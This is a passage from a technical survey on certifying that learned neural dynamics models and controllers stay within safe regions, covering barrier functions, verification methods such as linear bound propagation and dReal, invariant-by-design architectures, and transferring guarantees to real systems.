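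L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V, and L_p is the Lipschitz constant of the velocity with respect to p. A parameter error of ε changes the velocity by at most ε·L_p and therefore the rate of V by at most ε·L_V·L_p, which the margin is large enough to cover.

The main test is a planar segway, which falls over without active control. Its state is its tilt, speed and rate of tilt. The equations of motion are known except for errors of up to 2% in each of eleven constants. Only the three-layer controller is learned, so the proof applies to known equations under a learned controller, not to a learned model of the physics. Because those equations make L_p hard to estimate, Huang and colleagues also include the eleven constants in the grid.

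Each controller ran from 1,000 difficult starting states found by a search. Ordinary training kept 58.0% of the runs inside the set with the nominal constants and 50.4% with the worst constants the search could find. Training on the decrease of V, with states drawn evenly, raised these figures to 90.2% and 52.6%. Concentrating the training states on the boundary raised them to 100% and 68.9%, and the controller was certified for the nominal constants. Adding adversarial training, which searches for the worst states and constants, gave 100% in both tests and a certificate for the full 2% range.

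A certificate applies only to the exact model it was proved for. The controller with the nominal certificate keeps the nominal segway inside the set for all time, but it failed in 31% of the runs when the constants shifted by 2% or less.

The nominal proof used a grid spacing of 0.01 and took 3.1 seconds on a desktop processor. The proof for the full range took 3,285 seconds, or about 55 minutes. It started with a state spacing of 0.005 and, going by the spacings in the paper, 128 boxes of constants for each state. Around the states that failed, it reduced the spacing to 0.0025 and used 1,024 boxes for each state.

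A second experiment, on the CIFAR-10 image collection, shows what happens when a covering is too coarse. The state is a list of scores for ten classes, and the image serves as the parameters. The boundary consists of all score lists in which the correct class ties with another. The network's layers give it a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. With 367,000 boundary points, Huang and colleagues could certify none of the test images against small changes. They certified 27.4% with 5.5 million points and 33.5% with 41.3 million. CROWN certified 42.3% with the same 41.3 million points, but it took 240 seconds instead of 2.8.

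That network's last step adjusts the ten velocities so that the scores stay nonnegative and sum to one. CROWN cannot handle this step, so Huang and colleagues derived interval bounds for it. Since the total is fixed, a class's velocity is highest when its own raw output is at its upper limit and the other nine are at their lower limits.

### Sums of squares

Algebra can cover all states without sampling any. Take the tank with its heater at 5 °C per minute, and its constraint function h(T) = (T − 40)(80 − T). Multiplying out shows that

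ḣ + 0.1h = 0.1(T − 70)² + 30.

A square is never negative, so h satisfies the barrier inequality with α = 0.1 at every temperature, and anyone can check the proof by hand.

Sum-of-squares programming automates the search for such identities. The program lists the monomials up to some degree in a vector m(x) and looks for a symmetric matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues such that the expression equals m(x)ᵀQm(x). Comparing coefficients gives linear equations for the entries of Q, so the search is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle. If the inequality only has to hold where g(x) ≥ 0, the program also looks for a sum of squares σ(x) such that the expression minus σg is a sum of squares. The expression is then at least σg, which is nonnegative wherever g is. The coefficients of B can also be unknowns in the search, as long as they enter linearly, so that the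 program finds the barrier and its proof together.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that these methods generally require polynomial dynamics, inputs and barriers, as well as a careful choice of monomials. A network with tanh units is not a polynomial. The engineer can replace it with one but must then bound the replacement error. The size of Q is another obstacle. For an inequality of degree 8, Q has 210 rows with six states and 1,820 with twelve.

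The search can also fail when the inequality is true. For example, the polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative, but it cannot be written as a sum of squares of polynomials.

### Searching for a counterexample

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that make a logical formula true. To prove a barrier inequality, the engineer enters its negation, that some state has B(x) ≥ 0 and Ḃ(x) < −α(B(x)). If no state satisfies this formula, the inequality holds on the whole certified set. The solver dReal accepts formulas with exponentials, sines and tanh, so it can handle many neural networks as well as physical equations.

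dReal works on boxes of states. It cuts away any part of a box that cannot satisfy the formula, halves what is left, and repeats the process on each half. Some cuts are very effective. On the disc, dReal can solve a(θ) > 0 for θ by undoing the operations in the formula one at a time, which shrinks the search from the full circle to the weak strip. In a network with hundreds of units, each quantity depends on many others and a cut removes little, so the solver has to halve boxes again and again.

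If no boxes remain, dReal has proved that the formula has no solution. If a very small box remains, dReal reports that the formula, loosened by a chosen tolerance δ, has a solution. That box may contain a true counterexample or only a point that comes close to being one. If even the loosened formula has no solution, dReal will eventually find the proof, but the time can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

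### One linear piece at a time

An exact check is possible when the barrier B and the learned dynamics model f̂ are both ReLU networks. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit switches on or off along a hyperplane, and these hyperplanes divide the state space into regions where the network is linear. On each region where both networks are linear, ∇B is constant, so ∇B·f̂ + αB is linear and a linear program can find its minimum. Solving one program per region gives either a proof or a counterexample. B has a kink where two regions meet, so the inequality should hold there with the gradients from both sides.

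The number of regions limits the method. A hidden layer with 64 units makes at most 2,081 regions in two dimensions, but up to 83 million in six. With other dynamics, such as a physical equation containing a sine, the method must also solve a nonlinear problem in each region.

Vaisi and colleagues combine region enumeration with bounds that take less computation. Their two-stage algorithm certifies a barrier with one hidden layer for a discrete-time ReLU model.

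The first stage looks for boxes of states on which the inequality B(f̂(x)) ≥ γB(x) holds. CROWN supplies a lower bound l on B at the next state and an upper bound u on B at the present state. If l ≥ 0 and u > 0, any γ from zero up to l/u works throughout the box, because

B(f̂(x)) ≥ l ≥ γu ≥ γB(x).

If l is negative, the algorithm splits the box, stopping at a minimum size, and discards the pieces that are still undecided. It also discards boxes where B is negative everywhere, since they contain no certified states. The smallest γ from the remaining boxes works for all of them.

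The second stage traces one connected piece of the set B ≥ 0. It starts in the linear region around a chosen state and uses a linear program on each face to check whether B is positive anywhere on it. If so, the algorithm crosses that face into the next region. To save time, the forward pass crosses hyperplanes only away from the starting region. This misses parts of the set that fold back across a hyperplane already crossed, so a backward pass collects them. The piece must lie entirely within the boxes from the first stage. A final search covers the ball of possible next states to rule out a jump into another piece.

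In the first case study, Vaisi and colleagues fitted a network with 64 hidden units to 2,000 samples of a pendulum balancing upright. They then trained a controller with 5 hidden units and a barrier with 20. The first stage took 1.2 seconds and used 25 boxes, and the second took 8.3 seconds. For a bicycle model with three states and a barrier of 10 units, the two stages took 9.5 and 8.8 seconds. In two dimensions, doubling the barrier from 32 to 64 units roughly quadrupled the median time of the second stage. The time grew exponentially with the number of dimensions.

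In the pendulum proof, Vaisi and colleagues calculate the radius of the ball using an estimate of 0.8 for the model's Lipschitz constant, which looks too low. In their equations, the next angle is the present angle plus 0.01 times the angular velocity, whatever the controller does. If two states differ only in angle, their next angles differ by the same amount, so the true map has a constant of at least 1. A model that fits the pendulum well can hardly have a constant of 0.8. A value of 1.1 would increase the first term of the radius by 17%. The certificate may well still hold, but confirming this would require repeating the search with a proven bound on the constant.

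### Linear bounds

Interval arithmetic scales better than enumeration, but it forgets how quantities depend on each other. Take the network

N(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x)

for x between −0.5 and 0.5. The first term lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so interval arithmetic concludes that N ≥ 0. The true minimum is 0.5.

Linear bound propagation, the technique in CROWN, encloses each unit between two straight lines instead. On this range the first term is exactly x + 1. The second lies below the line 0.5x + 0.25, which joins its values at the two ends. Hence

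N(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (0.5x + 0.25) = 0.5x + 0.75,

which is at least 0.5. The lines keep track of x, so the parts that cancel in the network also cancel in the bound. For a deeper network, the program substitutes the lines of one layer into the next, choosing the upper or lower line according to the sign of each weight. The calculation consists mostly of matrix products, which a graphics processor can carry out for thousands of boxes at once.

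A barrier inequality also contains products, because the Lie derivative multiplies slopes by velocities. A product of two linear functions is not linear, but if p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, and so

pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀.

This bound and its counterparts for the other limits are McCormick relaxations, which are linear in p and q. When x is between 0 and 1, x(1 − x) is at most 0.25. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1, while the McCormick relaxations give 0.5.

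Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*, verify ReLU barriers by combining linear bounds on the dynamics with bounds on the barrier's gradient. Vertovec and colleagues extend linear bounds to barriers with tanh and other activation functions. They divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three, and treat each one as follows:

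1. They bound B from above and below by linear functions.
2. They write the gradient of B as a product of one matrix per layer, bound each activation function's slope by lines, and multiply the matrices with McCormick relaxations.
3. They replace the dynamics by a linear approximation around the simplex's centre, plus a proven limit on the error. If the dynamics are a neural network, linear bound propagation does this directly.
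4. They combine these bounds into a linear function that lies below the left-hand side of the barrier inequality, Ḃ + αB ≥ 0, with the best permitted input.

A linear function on a simplex takes its lowest value at a corner, so a triangle needs only three evaluations. If all the corner values are nonnegative, the inequality holds on the whole simplex. A simplex also passes if B is negative throughout, because it then contains no certified states. Bounds in the opposite direction can prove that the inequality fails somewhere in the simplex. If neither proof succeeds, the program splits the simplex in two across its longest edge and checks both halves.

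The table gives the results of Vertovec and colleagues. The network column lists the number of units in each hidden layer of the barrier. Every barrier passed on 100% of the state space.

| Benchmark | States | Network | Regions examined | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 (drone) | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timed out |
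| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | not applicable |
| Cart-Pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

Both methods checked the same networks, and where dReal finished, linear bounds were more than 300 times faster. Some of that gain may come from the graphics card, though it had only 6 GB of memory. Darboux is a standard test because sum-of-squares methods reportedly find no barrier for it below degree 6. The last two systems have control inputs. Cart-Pole, a cart that balances a pole, has only four states but required about 3 million regions and 36 minutes, so these results are not evidence that the method can handle ten states. All six systems have known equations. The method can be applied to a learned dynamics model, but Vertovec and colleagues did not test one.

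The small regions cluster where B or the left-hand side of the barrier inequality is close to zero. Elsewhere, even loose bounds are enough to determine the sign. For smooth functions, the error of a linear bound shrinks roughly with the square of the region's size, while that of a Lipschitz bound shrinks only in proportion to the size. In five dimensions, if the margin falls to a tenth, a Lipschitz covering needs 100,000 times as many points, and linear bounds need about 300 times as many regions.

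A score of 100% applies only to the box of states that the program examined. In the drone benchmark, the drone flies at constant speed and, within the permitted headings, never flies backwards. Every trajectory therefore eventually leaves the box, and the certificate rules out a collision only until then.

### What "undecided" means

A region is undecided when its lower bound is too low to prove the inequality and its upper bound is too high to disprove it. Often the inequality holds by a comfortable margin, and a few more splits would prove it. Sometimes it fails at a few states that the program has not yet isolated.

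The inequality may also hold with no margin. On the disc with pure rotation, ∇h·f̂ is exactly zero along the whole edge. Any bound that isn't exact gives a range from just below zero to just above it, and further splitting doesn't change that. The engineer has to prove such a case by algebra or choose a certificate with a margin.

The CIFAR-10 experiment shows how common undecided cases can be. Huang and colleagues' best network withstood a strong attack on 67.5% of the test images, and verification certified 42.3%. For the quarter of images that withstood the attack but had no certificate, it remained unknown whether a harmful change exists. Another of their networks, trained on well-chosen states but without a limit on its Lipschitz constant, withstood the attack on 74.8% of the images, yet verification certified none of them.

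### Giving counterexamples back to the learner

Training and verification can alternate in a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A learner fits a candidate barrier to sampled states, and a verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates the inequality. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists or when time runs out.

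The car in front of the wall shows how a candidate can satisfy the inequality at every sample and still violate it elsewhere. Suppose the car can brake at up to 5 m/s² and drive at up to 10 m/s, and the learner looks for a barrier of the form B = d − kv. Under full braking, Ḃ = 5k − v, which must not be negative at any speed. A smaller k certifies more states, so the learner takes the smallest one that works for its samples. With samples at 2, 4, 6 and 8 m/s, it picks k = 1.6, which satisfies the inequality at all four. The verifier then finds a violation at 9 m/s, where B falls at 1 m/s.

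The learner raises k to 1.8. If the next counterexample is at 9.5 m/s, it raises k to 1.9, then perhaps to 1.95, and k may keep approaching 2 without reaching it. A margin in training prevents this. Suppose training requires Ḃ ≥ 0.5, while the verifier still checks only Ḃ ≥ 0. The first candidate, k = 1.7, fails at 9 m/s. The second, k = 1.9, fails at 9.75 m/s. The third, k = 2.05, passes at every speed up to 10 m/s.

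dReal may return a state that comes close to violating the original inequality but still satisfies it. Adding such a state to the samples does little to improve the learner and can slow the loop down. Linear bounds can prove that a counterexample is real, so Vertovec and colleagues point out that their method could be used in such a loop. In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues make a verifier that bounds and splits regions part of the training.

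Set-based training divides the training region into boxes of states, and for each box the loss penalises the worst value that the bounds allow anywhere in it. Training can lower this loss by turning the velocities inwards or by making the network easier to bound. If the boxes cover the boundary and the bounds are sound, a loss of zero proves that the inequality holds at every boundary state. Each training step takes more computation, and loose bounds early in training can push the network towards functions that are too flat to be useful.

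Huang and colleagues' results support training with verification in mind, although they limited the Lipschitz constant instead of training on boxes. When they added this limit to the network that had no certified images, 42.3% of the images became certifiable, and the network's ordinary accuracy fell from 82.8% to 78.3%.

### Rounding errors

These proofs concern real numbers, but computers round them. In single precision, the format common on graphics processors, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. A verifier that rounds to the nearest number can turn a lower bound just below zero into one just above it, and report that the inequality is proved when it is not.

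Interval programs such as dReal avoid this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Programs that compute linear bounds on graphics processors usually round to the nearest number, so a reported bound of 10⁻⁹ does not prove the inequality. One remedy is to require a margin larger than the accumulated rounding error. In single precision, the sum of 256 terms whose absolute values total 100 can be off by up to about 0.0015, although the typical error is much smaller. Away from its weak spot, the disc has a margin of 0.2, well above this error.

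Optimisation solvers are also inexact. A semidefinite program returns a matrix Q that satisfies its equations only approximately, so a careful proof involves rounding the entries to fractions and checking the identity exactly. Linear-programming solvers also accept small constraint violations, and an enumeration of ReLU regions could in principle miss a very thin one.

The deployed network also rounds its arithmetic, so its outputs differ slightly from those of the real-valued function in the proof. They can also vary between processors that add the same terms in different orders. An engineer can treat these differences as a small disturbance to the velocity and require the boundary condition to hold with a margin that covers it.

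## Models built so that they cannot leave the region

Checking a finished model can be inconclusive, and every change to the weights requires a new proof. The alternative is to build invariance into the model. Engineers either choose a model form that satisfies the boundary condition for any weights, or correct the velocities that an ordinary network computes.

For the two competing species of Pacifico and colleagues, a suitable form is enough to keep the populations from turning negative. Suppose the model has the form

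dx/dt = x·N₁(x, y), dy/dt = y·N₂(x, y),

with two networks N₁ and N₂. On the side x = 0, dx/dt is then exactly zero, and training cannot alter that. A chemical concentration c needs a looser form because a reaction can start producing a substance that was absent. The engineer can write dc/dt = P(c) − c·Q(c) and end the network P with softplus, whose output is always positive. At c = 0 the rate is P(0), so the concentration can rise from zero but never fall below it.

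### Removing the outward velocity

Few regions have edges that fit so neatly into a formula. For the others, the simplest correction acts on the velocity itself. Let v = f̂(x) be the network's velocity at a boundary state and n the outward normal there, scaled to length 1. The outward component of v is n·v, and the correction subtracts it if it is positive:

v_new = v − max(0, n·v)·n.

The new outward component is never positive, so the boundary condition holds. No smaller change would satisfy the condition, because every permitted velocity differs from an outward v by at least n·v.

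On the disc with the weak spot, the velocity at θ₀ has an outward component of 0.2 and a component of 1 along the circle. The correction removes only the outward component, so the state slides along the circle until the strip ends, where the field pulls it inwards again.

But the corrected field is discontinuous, because the outward speed is 0.2 just inside the circle and zero on it. The field therefore has no Lipschitz constant, and the earlier proof of invariance no longer applies. Mathematicians have a separate theory for such sliding motions. In a simulation, the correction may never act, because a computed state almost never lands exactly on the circle. For example, an Euler step of 0.01 from a radius of 0.9995 at θ₀ leads to a radius of 1.0015, outside the circle.

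### Slowing down before the edge

The barrier inequality ḣ ≥ −αh gives a smoother correction. Among all velocities v with ∇h·v ≥ −αh, we look for the one closest to f̂. If f̂ already satisfies the inequality, it stays as it is. Otherwise the closest velocity lies in the direction of ∇h from f̂, so v = f̂ + c∇h for some number c. Setting ∇h·v equal to −αh and solving for c gives

v = f̂ + max(0, −∇h·f̂ − αh)·∇h/‖∇h‖².

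For the disc at θ₀, with α = 1 and the state at radius 0.95, h = 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The network's outward speed of 0.19 gives ḣ = −2 × 0.95 × 0.19 = −0.361, which is 0.2635 below the minimum allowed, −αh = −0.0975. Dividing this shortfall by the length of ∇h, which is 1.9, gives an inward push of 0.139. The push reduces the outward speed to 0.051 and raises ḣ to exactly the minimum.

At this angle, the correction starts at a radius of 0.845 and grows until it cancels the outward speed at the edge. With α = 10, it would start at 0.981. A larger α leaves more of the network's field uncorrected, but the field changes more abruptly near the edge.

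The formula divides by ‖∇h‖², which is zero at the centre of the disc. This causes no problem because h is 1 there and the correction is switched off. The same kind of formula needs more care when it enforces the decrease of a Lyapunov function V. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* that ∇V vanishes at the resting point, so the factor ∇V/‖∇V‖² grows without limit nearby. The corrected field may then have no finite Lipschitz constant.

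### Corners and several constraints

With several constraints, correcting the velocity for one at a time can fail. For example, at the corner of the wedge x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ ≥ x₂, the velocity (−1, 0) satisfies the first constraint but violates the second. Removing the component that violates the second gives (−0.5, −0.5), which violates the first. Alternating between the two corrections halves the violation in each round but never removes it.

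The remedy is to find the closest velocity that satisfies all the inequalities at once. This is a quadratic program, like the one in a safety filter, and in the wedge its solution is (0, 0). Inside the region, the program always has a solution if the correction can change the whole velocity, because zero velocity makes every ḣᵢ zero, which is at least −αhᵢ wherever hᵢ ≥ 0. The inequalities can conflict when the correction can change only part of the velocity, as with a car that must keep moving while it steers.

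### Correcting the weights or the inputs

Xiao and colleagues leave the velocity formula alone and change the network's weights while it runs. They call the method invariance propagation. The last layer of a neural ODE is usually linear, so the velocity is θz, where θ holds the weights of that layer and z the outputs of the layer before. The barrier inequality,

∇h·θz ≥ −αh,

is then linear in θ. At each solver step, a quadratic program finds the weights closest to the trained ones that satisfy it.

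For a single constraint, this is equivalent to the velocity correction. The smallest change to θ is a multiple of ∇h zᵀ, and it changes the velocity by exactly the inward push in the formula above. The push is the same if only some columns of θ may change, as long as those columns multiply at least one nonzero entry of z. This would explain why the mean squared error stayed at 0.44 when Xiao and colleagues adjusted 6, 20, 60 and 100 output weights on a spiral with forbidden areas. The running time rose from about twice to eight times that of the plain network.

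Weights in earlier layers affect the velocity nonlinearly, so choosing them directly would make the optimisation much harder. Xiao and colleagues instead let those weights change over time, for example as dθ/dt = u, and choose u. They impose a chain of two inequalities, as for a high-order barrier, and the second is linear in u. Further terms draw the weights back towards their trained values when the safety constraints allow it. The method needs smooth activation functions, so it cannot use ReLU. It can also act on an external input, provided that the input enters the dynamics linearly or through a similar auxiliary equation.

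Xiao and colleagues used a neural ODE as the controller in 100 simulated driving tests with a noisy laser scanner. A negative safety value means the constraint was violated. The controller's lowest value was −17.3 without the correction and 1.8 with it. A conventional safety filter kept the value at 24.6 by keeping the car unnecessarily far from the other car, and its path error was 0.96 instead of 0.36.

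### A penalty or a strict constraint

A state can have more than one right velocity. For example, a robot's training demonstrations may show people passing the same point on the way left and on the way right. Pérez-Dattari, Leiva and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Dynamics Flow*, represent such choices with flow matching, which generates a sample by moving a random vector along a learned field for one unit of auxiliary time. The resulting vector is a velocity for the robot, so different starting vectors can lead to different choices.

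At a boundary state, a velocity v is permitted if n·v ≤ 0. Let δ be the distance by which the moving vector lies outside this half-space. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues require δ to shrink at a rate of at least λδ, so at the end it is at most exp(−λ) times its initial value, or 1% for λ = 4.6. A margin can compensate for the remaining distance, but they set the margin to zero for the boundary condition, so the bound alone still allows a small outward velocity.

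They enforce such requirements in two ways. The soft variant adds a penalty to the training loss at sampled states. The engineer can choose the region, but a penalty on samples doesn't prove that the model stays inside it. The strict variant corrects the vector field inside the architecture, using the same kind of projection as before. In the experiments, it guarantees that every trajectory approaches a goal, because a learned Lyapunov function V decreases along every trajectory. Every set V ≤ c is therefore forward invariant, meaning that trajectories that start in the set never leave it. But training determines the shapes of these sets, so the vector field may still point outwards at the boundary of a region the engineer cares about.

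Both variants reached the goal more reliably than an unconstrained model. On 30 handwriting motions, 40% of the unconstrained model's trajectories failed to converge to the goal, compared with none of the soft variant's and at most 0.04% of the strict variant's. On a simulated chemical system with 1,682 state variables, the failure rates were 100% for the unconstrained model, 2.3% for the soft variant and zero for the strict one. These rates do not measure how often trajectories left a safe region. When a humanoid robot used the strict variant to insert a cylinder into a container, a few runs failed because the arm reached its workspace limits or was about to hit the robot's own body, constraints that had not been built into the model.

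The strict variant is also slow, because it has to compute an invertible network and its derivatives. In two dimensions it produced 17 velocities per second on a graphics card, compared with 342 for the soft variant.

### Bending the region into a ball

A region with a complicated outline becomes easy to handle after a change of coordinates. Liu, Wang and Manchester (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability*, train an invertible network g that maps the safe region onto the unit ball. In the ball, the state z = g(x) moves in a straight line towards the goal z* = g(x*):

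dz/dt = λ(z* − z).

A ball is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Mapping that line back to the original region gives a curved path that stays inside there too.

The barrier is h = 1 − |g(x)|². Its rate of change is

ḣ = 2λ(|z|² − z·z*) = −2λh + 2λ(1 − z·z*).

Neither z nor z* is longer than 1, so z·z* is at most 1 and the last term is never negative. Hence ḣ ≥ −2λh for every goal in the region and for any weights, provided that g is invertible. The architecture keeps g invertible by ensuring that it scales every distance by a factor between two positive bounds, μ and ν. These bounds also limit the speed to 2λ/μ, since two points in the ball are at most 2 apart. The region remains invariant even if the goal moves, as long as the goal stays inside.

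The region must be one that can be deformed smoothly into a ball. For regions with corners, Liu and colleagues replace the ball with another convex set. Holes are an obstacle because no smooth invertible map turns a room with a pillar in the middle into a disc. This form also cannot represent a state that circles forever, because every trajectory settles at the goal.

In one test, the network learned the outline of a two-dimensional corridor from 2,500 safe and 2,500 unsafe positions. It was trained for one goal, but its trajectories also reached another without retraining. The guarantee covers the region that g maps into the ball. If no sample came from a thin obstacle, that region may contain the obstacle.

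### Energy that cannot rise

*Safe-by-Design Learning* uses a form from physics, the port-Hamiltonian equation, which separates stored, lost and supplied energy. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* gives the model as

dz/dt = (J − R)∇H + Gu.

H(z) is a learned energy and u the input. J, R and G are matrices that may depend on z. The architecture makes J antisymmetric, so that ∇H·J∇H = 0, and gives R no negative eigenvalues. Along trajectories,

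dH/dt = −∇H·R∇H + ∇H·Gu.

Without input, the energy H cannot rise, so every set H ≤ c is forward invariant, with the barrier B = c − H. H is the energy function of a Hopfield network. It may have several local minima, but it always grows at large distances, which keeps these sets bounded.

An input can add energy, but the set stays invariant if, at every boundary state, the energy loss ∇H·R∇H is at least the most the input can supply, ‖Gᵀ∇H‖·‖u‖. The largest input size that this test can certify is therefore the smallest ratio of loss to ‖Gᵀ∇H‖ on the boundary.

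For example, let H = (q² + p²)/2, with position q and momentum p, and let the input be a force on p. If damping acts on both variables, with R = 0.1 times the identity, the energy loss on the unit circle is 0.1 and ‖Gᵀ∇H‖ = |p| is at most 1. Trajectories that start in the unit disk therefore stay there under forces of magnitude up to 0.1. Ordinary friction acts only on momentum, so the loss is 0.1p² and its ratio to ‖Gᵀ∇H‖ is 0.1|p|. This ratio approaches zero near p = 0, so the bound does not certify any positive force.

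The guarantee without inputs requires no further computation after training. With inputs, finding the smallest ratio of energy loss to energy supply means searching a curved boundary, and a proof needs a sound bound on that ratio. The paper derives one from the steepness of the energy H, the energy loss and the strength of the input across the boundary. In a test system with two energy valleys, the tolerated input shrank near the pass between them, where the energy is almost flat. This happens because the loss falls with the square of the slope, while the supply falls only in proportion to it.

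Here too, training determines the shape of the invariant sets, which lie in the model's internal coordinates (discussed in a later section). The energy equation rules out at least one important class of behavior, stable oscillations without input, although the paper remarks that the model can in principle approximate any vector field. Nearby trajectories would approach such a cycle while H never rises, so H would have to be lowest along the cycle. The slope of H would then be zero there, and so would the velocity, which means the state could not move around the cycle.

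### What the constraint costs in accuracy

The table compares prediction errors. Each row has its own unit, and lower is better.

| Test | Source | Reference model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral with forbidden areas | Xiao and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Simulated running robot | Xiao and colleagues | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| Handwriting | Pérez-Dattari and colleagues | 2.14 | 2.40 soft, 2.64 strict |
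| Small drone, 0.5 s ahead | *Safe-by-Design Learning* | 13.7 | 12.5 |
| Small drone, 5 s ahead | *Safe-by-Design Learning* | 1,364 | 369 |

A constraint that the real system obeys removes only wrong predictions, so it can lower the error. It did so for the drone over long horizons, where the unconstrained model drifts away. But on a flight pattern absent from training, the energy-based model was less accurate than the comparison model over the first half second and more accurate only later. On Silverbox, a standard test for system identification, its error was 0.42, compared with a published 0.29. The differences in the handwriting row are small compared with the variation between motions.

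A badly chosen α also causes errors, even when the real system is safe. With the heater at 5 °C per minute, the tank warms by 2 °C per minute at 50 °C. If h = 80 − T and α is 0.02 per minute, the model can predict warming of at most 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 °C per minute there. Raising α to 0.1 removes this error, because the real tank then stays within the limit at every temperature.

Harting and colleagues identify a similar loss in models with a built-in Lyapunov function. A common design requires V to fall at a rate of at least αV. Real trajectories that start on the edge of a resting point's basin stay on it, so V should stay constant there, but the correction pushes the state inwards at a speed of about αV/‖∇V‖. Harting and colleagues replace the required rate with ω(1 − V²), where ω is positive away from the resting point. This rate is zero at V = 1, which becomes the exact edge of the basin.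 They prove that such models can approximate any sufficiently smooth system throughout the basin of an exponentially stable resting point.

### Between solver steps

All these guarantees apply to the differential equation, and a numerical solver can break them. On the disc with pure rotation, the smooth correction does nothing inside the circle because rotation already keeps h constant. Euler steps of 0.1 carry the state outside, where the correction starts to push it back. With α = 1, the state settles at a radius of about 1.054 and remains outside the safe region. Steps of 0.01 reduce the excess to about 0.5%.

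The same caution applies to invariance propagation. Xiao and colleagues contrast it with truncation, which moves each computed state to the nearest permitted one without accounting for what happens between those states. Their theorem covers the time between samples if the correction acts continuously, but their algorithm computes the correction once per step, so the result still depends on the step length.

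Pérez-Dattari and colleagues build the Euler step into the constraint by requiring the next state to be closer to the goal than the current one, measured in the invertible network's coordinates. At a distance of 1 with steps of 0.1, a state heading straight for the goal may move at any speed below 20. If it heads 60 degrees away from the goal's direction, the limit is 10. Rare failures remain because the change of coordinates can vary sharply within a step.

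Liu and colleagues can avoid the solver altogether, since the straight-line motion has an exact solution:

z(t) = z₀·exp(−λt) + z*·(1 − exp(−λt)).

Applying the inverse of g to z(t) gives the position at any time without accumulating error from step to step. A robot that joins a few of these positions with straight lines could still cut across a corner.

### A model that cannot predict an accident

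The main objection to these models is that they cannot predict that the real system will leave the region. Suppose the tank's heater runs at 8 °C per minute and the engineer builds the 80 °C limit into the model with h = 80 − T and α = 0.5 per minute. Below 75 °C the correction is inactive, so the model can fit every reading perfectly. Above 75 °C the model warms by at most 0.5(80 − T) per minute and approaches 80 °C without reaching it. Fifteen minutes after starting at 40 °C, the model gives 79.8 °C while the real liquid is at 86.6 °C, so an alarm that relies on the model would never go off.

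A proof that this model respects the limit is correct but gives no information about the tank, since the same proof would hold for an untrained network with the same correction. The energy form of *Safe-by-Design Learning* would also be poorly suited to modelling the reaction that heats the liquid above 65 °C, because the reaction adds energy inside the tank.

Sometimes the choice of limits adds to the problem. For two simulated robots, Xiao and colleagues took 34 limits from the ranges of values in the data. A model with these limits cannot predict a joint angle outside the recorded range, even though the robot might be able to reach it.

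An engineer who wants predictions can keep the uncorrected velocity and record the size of the correction. In the tank example, the uncorrected model predicts warming of 2 °C per minute at 80 °C, a warning that is missing from the corrected model's output. The uncorrected velocity is most useful if the network was trained without the correction. Otherwise the training loss may not depend on the outward velocity that the correction removes, so the network can output any value for it.

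The objection is much weaker when the model's output is a command. Liu and colleagues' model plans motions for a robot that moves at whatever velocity it receives. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues turn each velocity into a target position for the robot's own controller. In both cases the engineer decides what the model should do, so excluding unsafe motions is part of the design. The design still has to allow for the robot's tracking error. If the arm can stray 1 cm from its target, the built-in region has to end at least 1 cm before the wall. If the model outputs a force or a steering angle instead, the resulting motion depends on the machine's dynamics, so the guarantee depends on knowing them.

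Built-in limits also suit quantities that have physical limits. A concentration cannot be negative, so a model that excludes negative values never rules out a correct prediction. The tank's 80 °C limit is different because the liquid can get hotter than that.

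## From the learned model to the real system

A safety proof for a learned model also holds for the real system if its margin is large enough to cover the model's error. Checking this takes a short calculation, but it is hard to find a defensible upper bound on the error, especially near the boundary of the safe region, where data are scarce.

### The transfer condition

Suppose that the velocities of the real system f and the model f̂ differ by at most ε(x) at every boundary state x. The real Lie derivative has two parts:

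∇h·f = ∇h·f̂ + ∇h·(f − f̂).

The second part is lowest when the error points straight out of the set, and it then equals −‖∇h‖·ε(x). The real system therefore satisfies the boundary condition if

∇h·f̂(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖·ε(x) at every x with h(x) = 0.

Dividing by ‖∇h‖ gives a simpler reading: at the boundary, the model must move inwards at a speed of at least ε.

The condition relies on Nagumo's theorem for f, so the real system must have unique solutions and ∇h must not vanish on the boundary. *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (Lavanakul, Choi et al., 2024) makes essentially the same two assumptions for systems with inputs. An engineer can check the gradient from h alone. But a smooth model is not evidence that the real machine is smooth, since a relay or dry friction can make the velocity of its state jump.

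If only the size of the error is known, the model's inward speed must be at least ε everywhere on the set's boundary. Wherever it is lower, a real system could deviate by ε straight outwards and leave the set without contradicting the error bound. It helps to know which equations can be wrong. In the example of the car in front of the wall, the distance shrinks at exactly the car's speed, so only the braking is uncertain. If the model's braking of 6 m/s² may be off by 1 m/s², the engineer designs the barrier for 5 m/s² and requires a distance of 10 m instead of 8.33 m.

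In discrete time, the error inside the set matters as well. If L_B is the Lipschitz constant of the barrier B, the requirement becomes

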